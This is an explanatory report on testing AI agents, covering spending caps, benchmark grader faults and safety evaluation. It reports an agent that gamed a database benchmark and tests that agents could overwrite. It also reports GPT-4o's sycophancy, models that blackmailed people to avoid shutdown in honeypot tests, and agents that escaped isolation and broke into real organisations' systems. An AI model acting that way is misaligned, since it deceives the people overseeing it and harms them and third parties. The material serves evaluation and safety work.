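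Unclear wording in a limit can lead to similar mistakes. AP2's budget rule states exactly that earlier payments plus the new one must be less than or equal to the maximum. Its rule for the number of payments requires the maximum to be greater than or equal to the "current occurrences". If a programmer takes that to mean only earlier payments, a limit of 12 allows a thirteenth. A test that attempts 13 payments shows whether the code has this error.

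### Caps in current payment systems

Companies that sell payment systems for agents now mostly enforce limits outside the model. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to do all the checking, even if a company uses a language model to communicate. The company that supplies the payment details must check the mandate's limits before releasing those details.

A signed limit offers no protection until a program enforces it. FARIGATE, a small vendor, makes software that checks AP2 mandates. According to its documentation, the software records limits on budgets and repeated payments, which are the limits that need a running total, but doesn't yet enforce them. A developer who sees a budget in the mandate could easily assume that it is enforced.

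Amazon's cloud business, AWS, puts each agent's payments in a session with a spending limit and an expiry time. An example in AWS's *Create a payment session* allows 100 dollars over 60 minutes. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes how the service checks each payment against the remaining budget before signing it, and returns the money to the budget if the signing fails. The model doesn't control the limit, so a malicious message can't get the model to raise it. AWS also separates permissions so that no single role can both raise a budget and spend it.

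The crash of Pash's agent suggests a weakness in limits of this kind. If a developer's software opens a new payment session whenever the agent restarts, the amount counted against the limit resets to zero. With ten restarts in a day, an agent with a 100-dollar limit could spend 1,000 dollars or more. The software has to keep the running total across restarts, just as it has to keep the record of the 52 million tokens.

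Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, requires anyone who sets custom limits on an agent's wallet to cap spending per transaction, day, week and month. If the owner sets no limits, the wallet can send up to 100 USDC a month. The default is sensible, but the caps cover only USDC and a similar digital euro. They wouldn't have applied to Lobstar Wilde's tokens, although a separate list of approved contracts (the programs that manage each token) could have blocked the transfer. Circle's limits also don't work on test networks, where developers practise with worthless money, so the boundary tests have to use small real payments.

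Fireblocks supports caps on single transactions and on total spending over a period, and its documentation warns against mistaking a balance check for a spending limit. Its agent software can check that the wallet holds enough for a payment. If the wallet does, the agent pays whatever the merchant asks unless a separate rule forbids it. Lobstar Wilde's wallet would have passed that check because it held 52 million tokens.

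Limits on model fees need the same care. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) points out that OpenAI's spending alerts only notify people, while a separate hard limit makes further requests fail. When a customer reaches a spending limit at Anthropic, requests fail with a general "invalid request" error. The agent's software therefore has to read the message to tell whether it should repair a malformed request or wait for a person or a new month to restore the budget.

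Some limits also take effect late. In two small tests in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026), an agent with a one-cent ceiling stopped only after estimated costs of 40 and 48 cents. The software detected the overrun but didn't prevent it. An overshoot of 40 cents hardly matters under a five-dollar ceiling on model fees. But a transfer tool that checked the limit only after paying would not have helped Pash, because nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer.

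### Limits set too tight

A low cap also blocks legitimate payments. With a limit of 300 dollars, Lobstar Wilde couldn't have sent the 4 SOL that the beggar asked for. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* warns that a scheduled payment over budget may fail only on its due date, days after the agent arranged it. Dakota therefore lets software check beforehand how much of the budget remains after subtracting scheduled payments.

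An agent may also retry a rejected payment or split it into smaller ones. The tool's error message should include the limit and an instruction to ask a person, and the software should stop the agent after a few rejections.

A company can require a person to approve large payments instead of refusing them all. Suppose the refund shop handles 10,000 refunds a month and 2% are above 100 dollars. A hard cap at that amount would leave 200 customers without their money. Reviewing those refunds at three minutes each would take staff ten hours a month. But if the threshold is 20 dollars and 60% of refunds exceed it, reviews would take 300 hours, and staff will probably start clicking "yes" without reading.

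The shop can choose a threshold by testing several against its past refunds and counting how many legitimate refunds each would have stopped. A new agent has no such history, and AWS advises starting it with a small budget and raising it as the agent proves reliable. Fireblocks recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the rules, which makes it harder for one employee to remove a cap.

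### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on June 4, 1996, failed because its software didn't check the size of a number and responded badly to the resulting error. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software in the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The software tried to convert a 64-bit number, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. The original number was too large.

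The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might cause it. They protected four and left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They also wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, on which the value had stayed within range, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The calculation served no purpose after Ariane 5 had lifted off, but the software kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed it.

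The way the system handled the error also contributed to the rocket's loss. The specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that the cause would be a random hardware fault and a backup could take over. But the backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. OpenClaw's recovery method had a similar flaw, because the summary it relied on had to pass the same check that had stopped the session.

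The right response to a violated limit depends on what the system is doing. A rocket can't pause in flight, so the Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of its corrective measures, also ruled out shutting down the processor. A payment can usually wait, so a transfer tool should refuse any payment over the limit and ask a person.

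No test of the unit used Ariane 5's flight path. The companies involved had agreed to leave the path out of the unit's specification, which the equipment tests followed. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the unit with a software model, partly because they considered the real one already qualified. The Inquiry Board concluded that feeding the real unit simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the fault. After the accident, a simulation with the actual flight path reproduced the fault.

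For Lobstar Wilde, the equivalent test would give the agent a new session with no memory of the old one, a wallet that already holds 52 million tokens, and a request for 4 SOL. The test would fail if the agent sent tokens worth more than 352 dollars. Somebody would have had to think of that situation in advance to write the test, whereas a 500-dollar cap in the transfer tool also works in unforeseen situations.

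## A database that passed its tests without storing data

A coding agent made a database about six times faster by no longer storing the values that clients gave it, and the database still passed every correctness test. The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica described the case at a conference, according to Lorica (2026) in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*. The tests covered the operation that failed, since they wrote data, read it back and compared the two, whereas nobody had tested Lobstar Wilde in the situation that caused its loss.

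The program was a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key, such as an address under a customer number, and returns it on request. Stoica's group had built Jitskit, a system in which AI agents write such stores from scratch. In each round, the agents propose a design, write the code, test it and use the results to plan the next version. They try to make the store handle as many reads and writes per second as possible. A read is correct only if it returns exactly what the last write saved under that key.

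*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database's speed suddenly rose sixfold after about 12 rounds without progress. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handled reads. The test data came from YCSB, a standard database benchmark, which calculates each value from its key and a small seed (a starting number). The agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the test read that key. In the group's usual YCSB test, 250 million 100-byte values take up 25 gigabytes, but their seeds take up only four, so the store could keep everything in fast memory instead of fetching values from disk.

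### A predictable test and a random one

Suppose a test saves the value 7 × key + 5 under each key. An agent that works out this formula can write a database that ignores every value it receives and calculates each answer from its key. The table compares this test with one that saves random numbers from 0 to 9,999.

| Key | Value saved in the predictable test | Value saved in the random test | Value the store returns in both |
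|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89 | 4,051 | 89 |
| 30 | 215 | 977 | 215 |
| 41 | 292 | 6,380 | 292 |

The store passes the predictable test on all three keys and would still pass with a million more. In the random test, it has a one-in-10,000 chance of returning the right value for each key, so a few keys are enough to catch the fault.

YCSB's values looked random, but they came from a generator that always produces the same values from the same seed, so the agent could copy it. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend hidden randomness that changes with every run. They also recommend testing the store after a restart and when memory is short. Those tests are useful for finding other faults, but the store in the example would still pass the predictable test after a restart because its program contains the formula.

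In another run, the keys in a data set from Meta were whole numbers with almost no gaps. An agent used each key directly as a position in a list instead of calculating a position from it, as is usual. With text keys or widely spaced numbers, this store would have returned wrong data. A test that shuffled the keys ruled out the shortcut, and switching to the proper method reduced speed by 17%. Liu and colleagues would still accept the shortcut as a good optimisation if the real keys were always like this and the specification said so.

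### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Stoica's group, attributes such failures to two gaps. A "requirement gap" is whatever the written requirements leave out or get wrong about what people want. A "model gap" exists when a test assumes conditions that differ from those in which people use the program. "Model" here means a description of the conditions of use, not a language model.

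Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever value a client supplies. It seemed too obvious to mention, and the researchers admit that they didn't think of it. That was the requirement gap. The model gap was that the test values followed a formula, which customers' addresses don't. Narrowing one gap doesn't necessarily narrow the other:

| Repair | Gap it narrows | Does the calculating store still pass? |
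|---|---|---|
| Write down that the store must keep any value a client supplies | Requirement gap | Yes, if the test data stay predictable |
| Test with values that the agent can't calculate | Model gap | No |
| Run the old test with more keys | Neither | Yes |
| Prove the store correct for all data the old test can produce | Neither | Yes |

The random values catch this fault, while the written requirement helps a reviewer who finds the trick decide whether it is acceptable. The requirement may also prompt someone to test other things that storing data involves, such as surviving a crash. This case may not even have had a requirement gap, because a sample specification that Liu and colleagues print already requires a read to return the last value written. The calculating store fails to do that for any value that doesn't fit the formula.

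A clearer example of a missing requirement came from an optimiser that had to spread work evenly across the parts of an AI model. It improved its score by sending some parts no work. More realistic test data would not have helped, because nobody had required every part to do some work.

A wrong assumption about test conditions can also cause harm during the test. In cybersecurity tests that it disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests with it, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. Krentsel and colleagues recommend checking that a test is isolated before it starts, and requiring the agent to stop and ask if its surroundings contradict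 what it was told.

### Passing by doing nothing and failing with a better answer

The calculating store passed a test it should have failed. Graders also fail work that should pass, and the τ-bench family of customer-service tests has examples of both mistakes.

In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that does nothing passes these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, the agent that does nothing beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

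An airline score of 38% is no evidence of any skill. That doesn't mean every agent's score is 38 points too high, because a working agent may refuse for the right reason, or fail the task by changing the ticket. The refund shop has the same problem with saved tickets where the agent should refuse. For those tickets, the test should also check that the agent looked up the order and told the customer why it refused. A team can find out how much of its suite has this weakness by running an agent that does nothing, which requires no model calls.

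Later versions of τ-bench repaired many tasks, but there is no clear sign that they closed this loophole. *SABER* (2025) introduced a version of both task sets with corrected answers and clearer policies. Princeton warns on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, and it offers the other 26 as a cleaned set. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, included many fixes from other users in its newer τ³-bench. Most of the faults these projects describe are wrong answers, contradictory policies and unclear instructions. Correcting answers doesn't help with tasks where the correct answer is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing still passes those tasks if the grader checks only the database.

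A test can also fail a good solution. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a better solution for the customer through a loophole in the airline's policy but failed the task as written.

Whether the grader was wrong depends partly on whose wishes count, since an airline might want to forbid a workaround that its customers like. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 15 places in the τ²-bench airline policy where a competent agent could justify more than one action. For example, the policy forbids changing flights on the cheapest tickets but lets all customers change cabin. It has no rule on whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight.

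Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such loopholes. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of trials on those seven and 64.5% on the rest, while two other models showed gaps of only about five percentage points. In one task about compensation, each of the three models failed all four of its trials. They tended to withhold a voucher because they applied the rule more strictly than the person who wrote the expected answer. The percentages for the seven tasks are rough because each model had only 28 trials on them, but 12 failures out of 12 are a good reason to examine the compensation task.

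τ³-bench changed the user instructions or expected actions in 29 airline tasks but left the policy alone, although one more sentence in the policy could settle the upgrade question for every task. Two tasks that depend on that question now have opposite answers, one permitting the workaround and the other refusing it. The retail policy also has gaps, but they caused no failures. Once the agent has modified an order, the tools reject further changes, so the agent cannot choose between the readings.

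### TestJack and the 4,487 passing solutions

Programming tests can miss faults even though the grader runs the agent's code. TestJack, an auditing tool from October 2026, found many in code that had passed. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TESTJACK* that a fixed test suite can't judge an agent that adapts. (Shuangjie Yao, the lead researcher, is not the Yao of τ-bench.) A suite checks only the behaviour its writers anticipated. An agent can run its code, see what happens and change its approach, so it may pass every test without doing the whole task.

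In one case, an agent had to make one compressed file smaller than another. It did so by cutting the end off a valid file, leaving data that no program could decompress properly. The official test compared only the files' lengths, so the solution passed.

TestJack starts with a solution that has passed the official tests. A language-model agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for places where the code may fall short, and writes a test for each suspected fault. The benchmark's reference solution must pass the new test, which guards against wrong expected answers, and the solution being checked must fail it. A second agent then discards any test that requires something that isn't in the task description, so that a solution doesn't fail merely for differing from the reference. If any test remains, TestJack rejects the solution.

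Yao and colleagues audited five benchmarks, using solutions by models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, which newer models have since replaced.

| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Rejected by TestJack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
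| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All five | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% | 33.2% |

The overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the rejected solutions. On the other four benchmarks together, TestJack rejected 18.6%, which is still a lot. The DeepSWE result is striking because the benchmark's developers wrote its tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks.

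Many rejected solutions may have missed an unusual case rather than cheated, since one miss is enough for rejection. A language model also makes the final judgement about what the task description required. Because TestJack audits only passing solutions, it can lower a score but can't restore credit for a good solution that the official tests wrongly failed, like Opus 4.5's flight booking.

The best evidence for adapting the tests comes from a comparison on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. SWE-ABS, a tool that strengthens a test suite before seeing any solutions, caught 9.9% of the solutions that TestJack's full audit rejected. TestJack's advance analysis of the tasks caught 13.4%. When TestJack also audited a few randomly chosen solutions to each task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, it caught 72.4%. These percentages treat the full audit as correct, which favours TestJack,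 but the difference is large.

This supports a narrower claim than Yao and colleagues make. Tests written before anyone has seen a solution miss many faults, but each test TestJack writes can join the fixed suite and catch the same fault next time. Checking that a file decompresses, or that a random value comes back unchanged, takes a few lines of code. A fixed suite can therefore test adaptive agents much better if its owners keep adding to it.

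A team that adds tests automatically, without reviewing them, could fail many good solutions. The cheaper method, which samples solutions, rejected 1,863 of the 2,931 passing solutions on those three benchmarks, and the full audit agreed with only 49.2% of the rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions.

### Repairing a test

Hidden test cases prevent an agent from tailoring its work to known answers. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) recommends them for closing the evaluation gap, which is the difference between the written requirements and what the tests check. They narrow the gap but don't necessarily close it. SWE-Marathon's tests were hidden, yet TestJack rejected more than half of the solutions that passed them, although these solutions came from only two tasks. Hidden cases generated from the same formula also wouldn't have exposed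 the database that calculated its answers instead of storing data.

The test cases also have to stay hidden from the agent. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive whose files an agent could overwrite without the password. The agent could therefore substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history from earlier trials, which is why each trial should start in a clean environment.

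Random test data can miss bugs if it doesn't vary in the ways that affect whether the code works. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, filled its inputs with random numbers but never changed the inputs' dimensions or memory layout. As a result, it overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

When a grader compares final states, Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every correct final state, checking that nothing else has changed, and choosing tasks that a trivial action can't satisfy. If the right action is to change nothing, the grader also needs evidence from the trace.

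People who read traces and code can find faults that nobody thought to test for. The reviewer caught the database that calculated values instead of storing them because a sixfold gain after a dozen flat rounds looked suspicious. A team can make this kind of review routine by setting a bound on the score, so that any unusually large gain goes to a reviewer before release. Very low scores deserve the same attention. Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails all of many trials on a task, the task is usually broken. A reference solution that passes all the graders shows that the task is possible.

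### What repair costs and where it ends

The computing costs are modest. A 50-round Jitskit run cost $79, and about 1% of that paid for an auditing agent that read the code every 15 rounds, looked for tricks and wrote new tests. TestJack's full audit is more expensive, at about $26,000 for three benchmarks, or nine dollars per passing solution. This estimate is based on the cheaper method, which cost $4,037 on those benchmarks, a saving of 84.6%.

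Human time is harder to save. Liu and colleagues found that most of their effort went into turning what they meant into something the agents could measure. To create SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers screened the tasks of an older benchmark, and TestJack still rejected 7.6% of the solutions that passed it. Scores from before and after a repair also can't be compared directly. If the refund shop changes its grader, it has to rerun the old version of the agent on the new grader to tell a regression from a stricter test.

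Even after the audits, Jitskit's stores weren't ready for customers. Each speed test lasted only 30 seconds, so the stores never filled up, and none of them could reclaim space from old data. One would eventually have overwritten old keys without warning. Another dropped some writes in a case labeled in a code comment as "extremely rare". Longer and harsher tests would catch some of these faults, but any test has limits and can miss faults that appear only beyond them.

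Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed while people's wishes and the world keep changing. For example, a company may realise only after its agent has paid a four-figure refund that it wants a person to approve large ones. Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions for narrow, fixed problems, such as whether a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers correctly. Checking every sum still doesn't show whether the circuit is fast enough or overheats.

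For everything else, they recommend gradual release and monitoring. For the database, a monitor could compare the values returned to customers with the values they wrote. It would need its own record of what customers wrote, such as a short fingerprint of each value, and keeping that record would reduce the speedup the agents had achieved.

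## What the release tests missed in GPT-4o's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed some dangerous ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. None of the release tests measured this behaviour, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery.

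The usual name for it is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as tailoring answers to win people's approval instead of improving the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists effects that went beyond flattery. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one case, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

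### Several improvements that failed together

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

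An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 6 and a flattering one 4, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 5 and 9. The total score is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 5.90 | 4.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
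| 0.60 | 0.40 | 5.60 | 6.00 |

Lowering the main signal's weight from 0.90 to 0.75 leaves the candid answer ahead. A second change of the same size puts it behind, although either change alone would have been harmless.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The two explanations are compatible, since a thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer just after reading it.

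### What each test showed

OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed data sets | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as those about suicide or health | Not reported separately |
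| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it "slightly off" |
| A/B test, which compares versions on a small share of users | Thumbs, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a release. Its ongoing research on emotional reliance on chatbots was not yet part of the release process.

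The A/B test was the least able to catch the model's sycophancy. It measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up. Sycophancy would therefore raise the model's score on the test, and adding more users would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Some expert testers were uneasy about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of good results from its evaluations and users, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, because a company that delayed a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But the good results were weaker evidence than they seemed, since none of them addressed the testers' concern.

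OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first account of the incident lacking in detail, compared its second to a good postmortem of a server outage.

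### Why a chat model's failure matters for agents

GPT-4o was a chat model in this case, so the harm came through words that people read and perhaps acted on, whereas an agent can do harm directly by calling a tool. The lesson about release tests still applies to agents, because developers approve both in much the same way, with fixed tests followed by a small trial on users.

Suppose the refund shop judges new versions of its agent by customer satisfaction. Out of 1,000 claims, the agent should refuse 100. The old version wrongly pays 10 of those, and the new one pays 70. If 95% of customers who get a refund are satisfied and 20% of those who don't get one are, satisfaction rises from 88% to 93%. An A/B test would favour the new version even though it makes 60 more wrong payments.

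### Tests for known harms

Before April, OpenAI had not made sycophancy a condition of release. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, so a future version could fail for being sycophantic. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good.

Such a test is not especially hard to write. A team could save the eating-disorder request with a rule that the reply must not praise hunger, and add other conversations in which users describe reckless plans. A person or a second language model would have to grade the replies, because a schema check cannot distinguish encouragement from concern. Like the refund suite, the set needs cases of both kinds, so it should also include users with sensible plans.

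Fixed tests are very good at keeping a known harm from returning. They still work after the people who remember the incident have left, and they cover updates that look too small to worry about. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

By 2026 OpenAI was running tests of this kind at more than one stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes the tests run before staff use. Some check for particular failures, such as the model bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of work in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to see how the new model tends to behave.

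Models go through more safety tests before public release. OpenAI publishes the results for its most advanced models in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. A good result in a system card is useful evidence about the harms the developer chose to measure, but readers still need to check which harms those were.

Developers also train models to do better on such tests. Anthropic reports that benchmarks and automated auditing tools now measure sycophancy, deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). It had Claude train other models, without human direction, to improve their scores on public benchmarks of this kind. The scores are then both a training target and a measurement, as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were for GPT-4o in 2025.

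### Training against a safety test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a safety test in *Teaching Claude Why*. They built on an earlier Anthropic study in which models acting as agents in fictional companies sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The new experiments used three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt the agent to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of trials on average.

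The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, and kept conversations in which the assistant resisted. Training on about 10,000 of these lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open and respect rules, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant now explained its ethical reasons instead of ignoring the temptation, and the rate fell to about 3%.

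The other approach used conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. The assistant has no goal of its own to protect and nothing to sabotage, so these conversations are much less like the test.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of harmful action |
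|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant also gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the honeypots alone. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often in situations far from that training than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

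Advice alone was not enough. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training. The content of the answers therefore mattered at least as much as the kind of conversation. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they weren't written about the honeypots.

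These results are limited because the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and an older version of the company's own audit. Kutasov and colleagues also don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Their general finding is still plausible, and *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for it. The researchers trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values.

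A safety suite's score can improve much more than the agent's behaviour does. Suppose the suite covers 10% of an agent's opportunities to do harm, and the agent does harm in 22% of cases, whether tested or not. Training then cuts the rate to 1% in the tested situations and changes nothing elsewhere. The rate measured by the suite falls 22-fold, but the true rate falls only from 22% to 19.9%. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it also makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

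Keeping the test questions secret doesn't solve this, because training on new scenarios that only resembled the honeypots was enough to make the score misleading. The held-back tests have to cover different kinds of situation, and developers can't tune the agent until those pass too. The refund shop has the same problem if it rewords its prompt until all 50 tickets pass, even though it trains no model. Those tickets can then show only whether an old fault has come back.

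Training directly on a test can still be sensible for a narrow fault that the developer mostly wants gone. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of one specific jailbreak. They saw blackmail, however, as a sign of a wider problem. Before Claude 4, Anthropic's safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools, which worked for chat but not for agents. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some training chats improved the honeypot results, even though the model never needed the tools.

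### One tool call in five settings

Even a well-trained model is only part of an agent. The shop's refund call for order W1042 and 40 dollars is in valid form and below the limit in every row of this table:

| Setting | Effect of the call |
|---|---|
| The tool is connected to a test copy of the database | No money moves |
| The customer has returned the kettle | She gets the refund she is owed |
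| The customer still has the kettle | The shop loses 40 dollars |
| The tool pays any card named in the chat, and a thief is writing | The thief gets the customer's refund |
| The warehouse software also pays when it scans a return | The customer gets 80 dollars |

The last two faults lie outside the model. Removing the option to name a card would stop the thief, and preventing the double payment requires a shared record of what the shop has already refunded. Combining two tools can also create a danger that neither poses alone. For example, an agent that can read every customer's orders may do little damage until it can also send email.

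OpenAI had a far more serious failure of this kind in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company's models wrote files to a service that stored software packages. Saving a file is normally harmless, but agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used these files to exchange messages. They also reached the internet through the service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

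The risk can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI sees a major change in risk when a model moves from isolated research to everyday use by staff, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, makes the related criticism that third-party safety testing has mostly examined models from the outside before release. It recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can examine permissions, security controls and monitoring as well as the model.

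*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems. It argues that regression and integration tests remain necessary but cover only part of what developers need to know, because failures often arise between the model, its memory, its tools and its users. The largest group of papers, 105, was mainly about evaluating behaviour, while only 14 concentrated on whether a result stays valid as the system and its surroundings change. These counts don't measure the quality of the evidence in either group.

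### A safety case for the refund agent

Developers therefore need a way to combine test results with facts about permissions, people and other software. Aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use safety cases for this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Its four parts are scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

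OpenAI began working towards safety cases in autumn 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be difficult, since new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The process OpenAI published in November requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence isn't good enough, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

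A refund shop can write a much smaller safety case. Its scope would be one version of the agent, with a named model, prompt and set of tools, handling 10,000 refunds a month for customers who have logged in. One objective might be that less than 1% of refunds are wrong, and another that no single trick can cost the shop more than it can afford. The argument then consists of claims, each with its own evidence:

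| Claim | Main evidence | What fixed tests can support |
|---|---|---|
| No order gets back more than its total, counting earlier refunds | A check inside the refund tool | Nearly all of it, if no other program can pay refunds |
| Money goes only to the card that paid | The tool has no field for another card | Nearly all of it |
| The agent can read only the logged-in customer's orders | Database permissions | Most of it, by trying to read other customers' orders |
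| The new version refuses bad claims as well as the old one | Regression suite with repeated trials | The kinds of claim in the suite |
| Less than 1% of refunds are wrong | People check a random sample of recent refunds | Very little |
| No customer can talk the agent into a wrong refund | None that would be sufficient | They can only disprove it |
| Staff notice a sudden rise in refunds and stop the agent within a day | Alarms and practice drills | That the alarm goes off, but not that somebody responds |

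Fixed tests work best for the first three claims, which concern ordinary code with clear limits. The fourth needs enough trials to detect a loss that matters. The fifth needs a random sample of about 300 recent refunds with no errors, based on the 3/n bound.

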